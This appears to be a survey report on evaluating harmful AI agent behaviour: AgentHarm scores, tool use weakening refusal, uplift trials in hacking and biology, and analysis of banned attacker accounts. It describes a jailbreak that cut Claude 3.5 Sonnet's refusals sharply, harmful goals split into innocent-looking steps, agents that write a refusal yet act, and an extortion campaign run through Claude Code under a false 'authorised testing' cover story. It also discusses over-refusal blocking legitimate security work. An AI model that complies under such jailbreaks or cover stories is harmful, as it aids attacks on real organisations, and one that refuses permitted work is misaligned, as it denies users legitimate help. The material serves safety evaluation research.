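A ranking by harm score alone rewards this kind of incompetence. *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard from Princeton University, puts Llama-3.1 405B first of six models from 2024, with a harm score of 7.5%, though it earned only 27% on the harmless tasks. An agent that did nothing at all would beat it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) proposes a combined score, the harmonic mean of the harmless-task score *b* and one minus the harm score *h*:

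combined score = 2*b*(1 − *h*) / (*b* + 1 − *h*)

On the leaderboard's figures, this is 0.42 for Llama-3.1 405B, 0.81 for a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.82 for OpenAI's o1, so the first-ranked model drops to last.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried a generic jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training, which they adapted slightly from one written for chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 85.2% to 16.7%, and its harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7%. When it complied, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as on the harmless tasks, so the jailbreak hadn't made it less capable. The same prompt failed against Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1 405B, which refused more than 90% of the tasks.

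Models still differ widely on AgentHarm. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) ran seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on 208 of its scenarios and found that some refused almost nothing. It detected refusals by searching for terms such as "I cannot" and "harmful". This method is rough because an agent can say that something is harmful and then do it.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Anthropic tests its newer models on its own sets of tasks. One consists of 61 malicious requests to Claude Code, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each model gets every request ten times. Another consists of 112 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a computer. These involve surveillance, harmful content and abuse on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) published these refusal rates in October:

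| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 improved a great deal on Haiku 4.5. Its help with the permitted coding requests also rose, from 88.7% to 98.9%, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

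More capable models don't reliably refuse more often. Opus 5.5 refused slightly less often than the much smaller Haiku 5.5 on both tests. Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, had refused 93.75% of the computer tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But differences of a few points probably mean little, because that card, from September, gives Mythos 5.1 refusal rates of 90.3% and 85.7%, each about two points from the October figures.

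At the October rate, Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse about 14 of the 112 computer tasks. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, such as misuse classifiers, so fewer would presumably get through in practice.

Anthropic measures skill at influence campaigns separately, using a version of the model with less training to refuse. The agent has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. The simulation bans accounts and limits posting to test whether the agent adapts. At the hardest level, this version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Opus 5. The ordinary versions refused to take part.

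Of all these tests, the campaign comes closest to an open-ended harmful goal, because the agent has to plan for weeks and deal with setbacks. The scores suggest that the ordinary model fails to run such a campaign mainly because it refuses, not because it lacks the skill. But Claude also played the people the campaign was meant to influence, and real voters might have reacted differently. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive.

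### The same request in chat and with tools

Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the AgentHarm tasks so that they required only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these, compared with 50.0% of the agent versions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 95.5% and 88.6%. A model's behaviour in chat may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, examined this gap with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. The prompts come in matched sets of three, which present the same request as a plain chat message, to a model with tools, and to a model with tools with added pressure to comply. The tools could, for example, place a trade, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. Twenty rules written in ordinary code define the forbidden tool calls, such as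 those that request protected data or omit a required authorisation.

The main measure covers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat. It is the share of these for which the same model made a forbidden call once it had tools:

| Model | Refused in chat | Of these, forbidden call with tools | Of these, forbidden call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
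| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but when given tools, it made a forbidden call for about 150 of those 289. Command R made few forbidden calls, but this may be because it tends not to use tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

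False alarms can't explain the gap, because the rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of the harmless runs. Differences in wording might explain some of it, since the chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the other prompts named specific tools to use.

Applying the 10–52% range to today's leading agents would be a mistake. All five models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), the largest dates from 2024, and each had only one chance to act, whereas agents normally act repeatedly in a loop. The system prompt (the developer's instructions) also made a large difference for some models. When it stressed safety, the gap was 11% for Llama-3.1-70B and 3% for Gemma, compared with 37% and 25% under a neutral prompt, while the gap for Mistral-7B hardly changed.

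The effect also appears in stronger models, though it is smaller. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave eleven image-reading models harmful requests paired with a picture, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The models answered once without tools and once with tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text and running code.

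Every model refused less often with tools, on all three sets of requests. The average rate of failing to refuse rose by 5.7 points, from about 32% to 38%. GPT-5.4 had the smallest increase, from 14.6% to 16.8%, and GLM-5V-Turbo the largest, from 38.7% to 51.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.8% to 25.5%. It is surprising that the tools weakened refusal at all, because they only helped the models examine the picture and gave them no new way to cause harm.

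### Why refusal may weaken

The simplest explanation is that developers have mostly trained models to refuse in conversation. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports kinds of misuse on graphical interfaces that were rare or absent in text. The card concludes that standard alignment training is "likely less effective" on graphical interfaces. ChaosGPT may have been an early case of this gap, since its second agent refused while its main loop carried on.

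Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside their five models. They found a pattern of internal activity that differs between harmful and harmless chat requests, and measured its strength at the moment when the model decides what to do. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Its strength also predicted forbidden calls fairly well. Given one run with a forbidden call and one without, it could be used to tell which was which 76–86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

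Restoring the weaker pattern to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the forbidden calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. For most of the models it prevented fewer than half, so something besides the weaker pattern must also be involved.

Another possibility is that the model gives less weight to the harmful request as the record grows. Takehi and colleagues took requests that a model had refused without tools and found that the more tools it called, the more often it failed to refuse them. This is weak evidence, because a model that is going to help has more reason to call tools than one that is about to refuse. Repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The content of the tool results seems to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that returned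 the picture unchanged led to about the same failure rate as a real one, roughly 34%.

*SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on tasks where no single step looks harmful and the harm becomes clear only from several screens taken together. Open-weight and flagship models that acted without reasoning first carried out the harm in 70.9–91.6% of the tasks. With reasoning, the range fell to 17.5–51.9%. They completed nearly all of the harmless versions of the tasks, so they were neither incapable nor refusing at random. The proprietary models did much less harm, and did none when the researchers stated the hazard explicitly. Those agents evidently could avoid the harm, but did not always recognize it from the screens alone.

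A person can also deliberately break up a harmful goal so that each request looks harmless. Che, Poveda and colleagues studied this in *Script Kiddie Uplift* (2026), focusing on "script kiddies", attackers with little skill who stand to gain the most from AI-written code. They divided eight cyber attacks that a novice might attempt into steps and tested ten models from mid-2025 on them. The models rarely refused a step, even though they recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most produced complete, working code.

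In the study, 38 novices then made 101 attempts at these tasks. Those with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and did better in seven of the eight tasks. In a second analysis, which compared effects task by task, the estimated effect was also positive but not statistically significant. Among people who worked both with and without the code, the weaker performers gained the most.

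This is some evidence of modest uplift. Experts had checked that the steps were feasible, whereas a real novice would have to work out a plan alone or reveal the goal to a model to get one. Still, better refusal training may not help much if each request is innocent by itself. A person or another program would have to look at the requests together.

### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

Andriushchenko and colleagues say that simulated tools make the tasks easier and less realistic, and that the scores are only a proxy for harm. In the passport task, the agent finds a forger within a few searches, nobody asks for payment, and the run ends with an email. Full marks show that an agent is willing to order a forged passport, but not that it could obtain one. Many of the people offering forged passports on the dark web are presumably scammers, and AgentHarm doesn't test whether an agent could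 recognize them.

The standard instructions in AgentHarm may also lower refusal rates, because they tell the agent to use all necessary tools and not to ask the user any questions. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse anything malicious or illegal, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 48.9% to 82.6%, and Mistral Large 2's from 1.1% to 32.7%. A company that deploys an agent can add this instruction, but a malicious user who sets up the scaffold will leave it out.

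In other ways, AgentHarm is too easy a test. The user sends one message and never argues, rephrases or tries again, but people with a real criminal purpose are unlikely to give up after one refusal. With the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score was 65.1% for a single attempt and 79.7% for the best of five.

A high refusal rate can also block legitimate work, especially in computer security, where defenders do many of the same things as attackers. Someone testing their own company's website for weaknesses may send an agent the same request as an attacker would. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it reported that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones. Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of permitted requests, but that test left out the misuse classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers around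 Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless work because it has chosen a wide safety margin.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* found the same drawback outside security. Ordinary agents rarely refused the harmless versions of AgentHarm's tasks, but every defence the paper tested made refusals substantially more common. Much of the drop in useful work came from these refusals rather than from agents failing at tasks they attempted. A developer could therefore report a lower harm score after making the agent worse for nearly everyone who uses it.

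### What a refusal score leaves out

A model can write a refusal and act anyway. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models harmful requests along with the address of a relevant web page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model opened the page, it also wrote a refusal. Anyone reading only the text would have counted those runs as safe. A model that opened the page and then declined to help may have done no damage, but the same behavior could do harm with a tool that sends payments.

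Counting only tool calls would also be misleading. One of the seven, Mistral-7B, opened the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly from its training data.

An agent can have a low harm rate without refusing harmful tasks. In *SEAM*, GPT-6.1-sol at high effort carried out the harm in only 0.2% of the tasks, but in 93% of its runs it looped until it reached the step limit. This is an overrun, so the low harm rate offers no reassurance about a later version that doesn't get stuck. Three of the five proprietary models completed only 24.2–65.5% of the harmless twins, so their low harm rates came partly from failing to complete tasks.

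An agent can also finish its task but do harm along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses one program to check whether a coding agent completed its task and another to check whether the harmful outcome occurred. Each run counts as a safe success, a harmful success or a failure. Frontier agents completed more than 95% of the tasks on average but had trouble avoiding the harm. A refusal rate is of little use here because the agents were doing what they had been asked to do.

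A refusal score also does not measure uplift. An agent that completes a harmful task gets the same score whether its user could have done the task alone in ten minutes or not at all.

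## Trials of what agents add for less skilled people

Trials of uplift have so far given very different results in computer security and biology, and the results in computer security seem to have changed within a few months.

### How researchers measure uplift

These trials use a method from medicine, the randomized controlled trial. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign each to work with or without AI, give everyone the same tasks and compare the results. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might be keener or more skilled than the rest. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 used random assignment. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

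Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer, because some of these studies find that AI doesn't help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. The research institute RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance, the UK AI Security Institute for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for the improvement of one model version over another.

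The control group usually has the internet but no AI, since people without a chatbot can still search. Keeping AI out has become harder because search engines now put AI answers above their results. One trial had its control group use a search page without these answers. Another blocked AI tools on its laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in its control group still admitted to using AI occasionally. Comparing a new model with the internet alone also doesn't show how much it adds to the free models that everyone already has, which a company may want to know before a release.

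The choice of participants matters just as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants in most fields. In chemistry, for example, they needed at least one college-level course but could not have completed a degree. The 527 participants wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Some participants used an unreleased model from the start, some used only the internet, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day.

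An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in all four fields, in 19% to 69% of cases. Good answers from a model are therefore not enough to show uplift, because the control group may find similar information with a search engine, or users may fail to turn good answers into better plans. Amazon then added safeguards and reports that the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are predictions.

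### Ratios and percentage points

A single result can sound large or small depending on how a paper expresses it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer. After statistical adjustment, novices without AI got about 5% right, and novices with AI got a little over 17%. There are three ways to compare these figures:

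- gain in percentage points: 17 − 5 = 12
- ratio: 17 / 5 = 3.4
- odds ratio: (17/83) / (5/95) ≈ 3.9

Novices with AI gave 4.16 times as many right answers per wrong answer as the comparison group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The difference between 3.9 and 4.16 is probably due to rounding. The paper's headline presents this odds ratio as a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy, but accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

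A ratio also doesn't show the starting success rate. Rises from 2% to 20% and from 60% to 78% are both gains of 18 percentage points, but the first is tenfold and the second only 1.3-fold. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is fourfold but adds three successes per thousand attempts, and whether those matter depends on what people are attempting.

### Asking a chatbot or delegating to an agent

A novice using a chatbot has to ask the right question, understand the answer, carry out the step and describe what went wrong. Trials with chatbots therefore measure the person and the model together, and the person may be the weaker of the two. With an agent, the novice can state the goal and leave the agent to run the commands and read the error messages.

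*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied student hackers in a "capture the flag" contest, where players look for security flaws in specially prepared programs and systems and submit a hidden piece of text as proof of success. Over 24 hours, 41 participants could use an AI assistant. Many planned to work with it step by step but ended up handing over whole tasks. Their prompts often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. Less experienced players tended to repeat a request in the hope of a better answer, though some complete beginners used the assistant to learn what they were missing and solved challenges they otherwise could not have solved.

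The researchers also ran agents on the same 17 challenges without human players. The best agent cost about $96 and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place. The study had no group without AI, so it didn't measure uplift, but the results suggest that a novice may do better by delegating the work to an agent than by taking part.

Data from another competition seem to contradict this. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 120 teams that used agents and 958 that didn't, in a contest run by the company Hack The Box. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. But the company did not assign agents at random, so the weaker teams that used them may have differed from those that didn't.

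*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study of one of its two authors, a computer science student with no hacking experience who used an agent framework on competition challenges. The student found that the framework made starting easier by providing an overview and a structure. The paper compares the student's performance with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same challenges, but without significance tests, which would mean little for a single case.

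### RAND's trial with the chatbots of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level with hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 participants, some novices and others with a technical background. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attack chains, each covering an attack from first step to last. Half had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

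AI generally did not raise the completion rate for full chains by a statistically significant amount at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This may mean AI narrows the gap between skill levels, as it has in some other studies, but RAND describes the evidence as limited.

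The 18-point gain is so uncertain because the trial was small. Suppose half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and around half of these novices completed the chain. Chance alone could then easily produce a difference of up to 22 points between the two groups.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks that AI gave novices basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant, and they would be hard to interpret even in a larger trial, because AI may change who finishes.

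Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half had a request refused, and 40% of those, or about one in five of the whole group, had to follow up at least three times.

### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, four weeks after that report came out, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the model fees totalled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only a little, to work around processes that had hung.

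| | Trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Three attack chains | The same |
| Models | From 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Available in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of AI | Chatbot | Agent |
| Who did the work | 157 participants, half of them with AI | The agent, with light supervision by researchers |
| Comparison | Random assignment to AI or no AI | Results of the earlier participants |
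| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them all |

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the AI of April 2026 has made offensive hacking much more widely available than the chatbots of 2025 did, and that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete these challenges.

RAND changed the models between its two studies and also switched from a chatbot to an agent, so the studies can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. Testing the 2025 models in an agent and the 2026 models in a chatbot would help separate the two effects. Both probably matter. When Tang and colleagues tried four agent designs with three Claude models, the designs all did about equally badly with the weaker models but differed sharply with the stronger ones.

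The follow-up also had no novices, so it did not strictly measure uplift. This matters less than it would in a chatbot study, because the prompts required no expertise and the agent did nearly all the work. A novice would still have to install the program, notice when a process has hung and deal with any refusals. Most people could probably do this, perhaps with a chatbot's help, but only a trial with novices could establish how many.

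One of the models also found another model's progress on the same system and used it to save time and money, so the time and cost reported for that run are slightly too low. RAND also sees a danger in this, because agents might exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

A more serious limitation is that nobody was defending the systems. In a real company, staff or software might notice the intrusion and stop it, and AI may be helping them too. The follow-up therefore shows that an unskilled person with an agent could probably break into a vulnerable system that nobody is watching. Many systems fit that description, and Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched ones now or very soon. Novices used to depend on code written by more skilled people. Even with AI-written code from mid-2025, those in the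 *Script Kiddie Uplift* study got less than one step further on average.

Other evidence also suggests that the operator's skill matters less than it used to. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks of up to 32 steps. Each generation did better than the last. Using more computing power on a run also improved the results, which costs money but takes no extra skill. The share of accounts banned for misuse that Anthropic rates as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between two six-month periods.

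### Biology on a computer

Much of the work in biology happens in a laboratory, where a language model can give advice but can't handle the equipment. Two trials published in February 2026 tested laboratory work and non-laboratory work separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested the computer-based part with problems from eight sets of questions and tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Only the programming part was randomised, and the interval around 4.16 is wide because the trial had only a few dozen people.

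Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts who could use the internet. The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The exception was a task for which every participant received the key scientific paper in advance. On that task, the group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with AI scored 53.4%, which is no real difference. Perhaps much of AI's benefit in the other tasks came from help with finding the right information.

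The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%, presumably because they asked poor questions or overruled correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored higher than the best model alone (27.8% against 21.1%), but a few participants had found some of the questions online.

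### Biology in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much LLMs help novices with practical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions attempting five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers randomly gave 77 access to leading models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone.

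The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

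The trial found some signs of a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the three central tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

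The result surprised experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events), who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the central tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

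### Tacit skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that the work depends on tacit skill, which people acquire by practising and watching rather than by reading. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the skills needed for complex laboratory procedures as one of the main barriers to novices making biological weapons. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, probably because a video can show how a movement should look. The AI group found the models less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

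The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, but it turned out to be easier than that. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that much of the trouble came earlier. They reread the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a planning step that required only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting part of this step right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had ended up with a plan that could have worked, and that the models had often given participants wrong advice.

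Twelve people in the AI group completed the task that depended on this plan. That is 21% of the original 56, which makes the practical work look very hard, but 41% of the 29 who had a workable plan. The second figure may be a little high, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, it means that a lack of tacit skill would account for fewer of the failures.

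Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials could find more uplift. Even with a perfect plan, though, a novice would have to do the practical work. This is the main difference from RAND's challenges, where everything happened on a computer and the agent could take over the whole task.

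### Motivation and safeguards

Trials begin with people who have already agreed to try, so they can't show whether AI would lead more people to try. This matters because

number of successes = number of people who try × success rate

Suppose that 100 people attempt an attack and 5% succeed. If AI leads another 100 people to try and the success rate stays at 5%, the number of successful attacks doubles from five to ten, but a trial would show no uplift because the success rate hasn't changed. RAND's finding about onboarding suggests that this is a real possibility, at least for hacking. An agent also reduces the motivation a person needs, because waiting an hour takes less determination than struggling for eight.

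Paid volunteers may also behave differently from criminals. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 25 of the 153 still left early or missed too many sessions. Someone with a real grievance might persist longer, or might give up sooner without the pay.

The trials also treated safeguards differently. RAND's participants had to deal with refusals, so that trial may underestimate what they could have done with an unrestricted model. In the laboratory trial, the models ran without their safety classifiers, so the classifiers can't explain the weak result. The uplift would presumably have been no larger with them on.

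Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely hindered their participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But that figure would include anyone who never mentioned safeguards, and some participants may never have triggered any. A question from a biology test is probably less likely to trigger a filter than a request from someone openly planning an attack.

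### How quickly a trial ages

One of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last weeks. The results appeared six months after the final session. METR's figures suggest that the length of task agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it would roughly triple in that time. RAND's trial became outdated even faster, since newer models had solved all of its challenges before its report came out.

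The way people use models also changes. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture, although pictures can help with troubleshooting. METR's author notes that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and that other companies may need months to build useful tools around it, so a trial may underestimate what the same model will eventually let people do. The comparison with the control group also changes as AI spreads into ordinary search engines and software.

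The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so repeating it for every new model isn't realistic. An author at METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker automated tests in between. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are there. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are worrying, but it can't do that once anyone can download the model.

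*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and AI. RAND's result for chatbots is already weak evidence about people who have agents today. The laboratory result may stay relevant somewhat longer, because newer models can correct a novice's plan but can't yet do the practical work.

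## Attackers' use of agents, as seen by providers and investigators

AI providers have records of real attackers, rather than volunteers playing the part in a trial. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The people behind these accounts chose to attack, unlike the testers in 2026 whose agents attacked systems without being told to.

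### What 832 banned accounts were doing

The team selected the 832 accounts from those that automated safeguards and human investigators had found, keeping the ones with enough detail to classify the attackers' methods. They are neither all the accounts that Anthropic banned for such activity that year nor a random sample of them. The team summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods.

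This produced 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, so an "action" seems to mean one technique used by one account rather than one command. An agent can issue thousands of commands in a single attack.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising malicious code or files | 64.7% |
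| Collecting data from compromised computers | 55.9% |
| Disabling or getting round security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Most attackers used Claude to prepare their attacks, and only 54 used it to spread through a network they had already entered. About 80% misused Claude Code, but some of them may have used it only to write malicious programs, not to run autonomous attacks.

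The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 reflect how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 reflect the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months.

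Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. Part may also come from the score itself, because a stronger model can contribute more to an attack even if the attackers haven't changed. They also conclude that more attackers are using AI, but a rising share within a selected sample can't show that.

Attackers' behaviour probably really did change somewhat, though. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, AI-assisted phishing, which usually comes before a break-in, fell by 8.6% between the two periods, while the use of AI to look for valid accounts inside already compromised systems rose by 8.9%.

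### What a provider cannot see

The 832 accounts can't show how common misuse is or how often Claude prevents it. Anthropic can see what people send to Claude and what comes back, but not what the same people do with other companies' models, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any provider. The accounts also leave out attackers careful enough to avoid a ban, and probably many who gave up after a refusal and so left little activity to classify.

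They can't show uplift either, because they have no comparison group. Anthropic's investigators estimate how much speed, scale and depth an attacker gained, but these estimates are judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

Companies also have interests in how they present such cases. A provider may want to look vigilant or to make its models look powerful, and a security firm sells protection against the attacks it describes. But Anthropic also admits in its reports that criminals got its own product to work for them, sometimes for weeks, which is unflattering to the company.

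### Is orchestration more important than skill?

Guru and colleagues also make the bolder claim that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Orchestration here means using a scaffold that lets an agent link the stages of an attack and decide for itself what to do next.

The team argues, in part, that skill predicts risk poorly. When it removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill would account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors*.

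The weak correlation may be partly an artefact. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, which can be misleading. For instance, an expert who delegates everything may write very simple prompts. Such errors would make skill look less important than it is. The data may also leave out the most skilled attackers because they were never caught.

The evidence for orchestration comes mainly from one case, an espionage campaign that received the maximum risk score of 100. Its operators used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones, so the number of techniques evidently doesn't explain the score. But MITRE's catalogue has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues couldn't count it across the 832 accounts the way they counted malware. Part of their claim is also a prediction that scaffolding will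 become the distinguishing feature as more attackers adopt the same techniques.

A more modest version of the claim has better support. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted risk scores as well. Some of that gap results from how the score is calculated, because it includes potential damage, and an attacker already inside a network can do more damage.

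### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The operator was apparently skilled. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describing the case as an example of one sophisticated person doing what might have taken a team of sophisticated people. The operator had given Claude Code a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, target priorities and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing.

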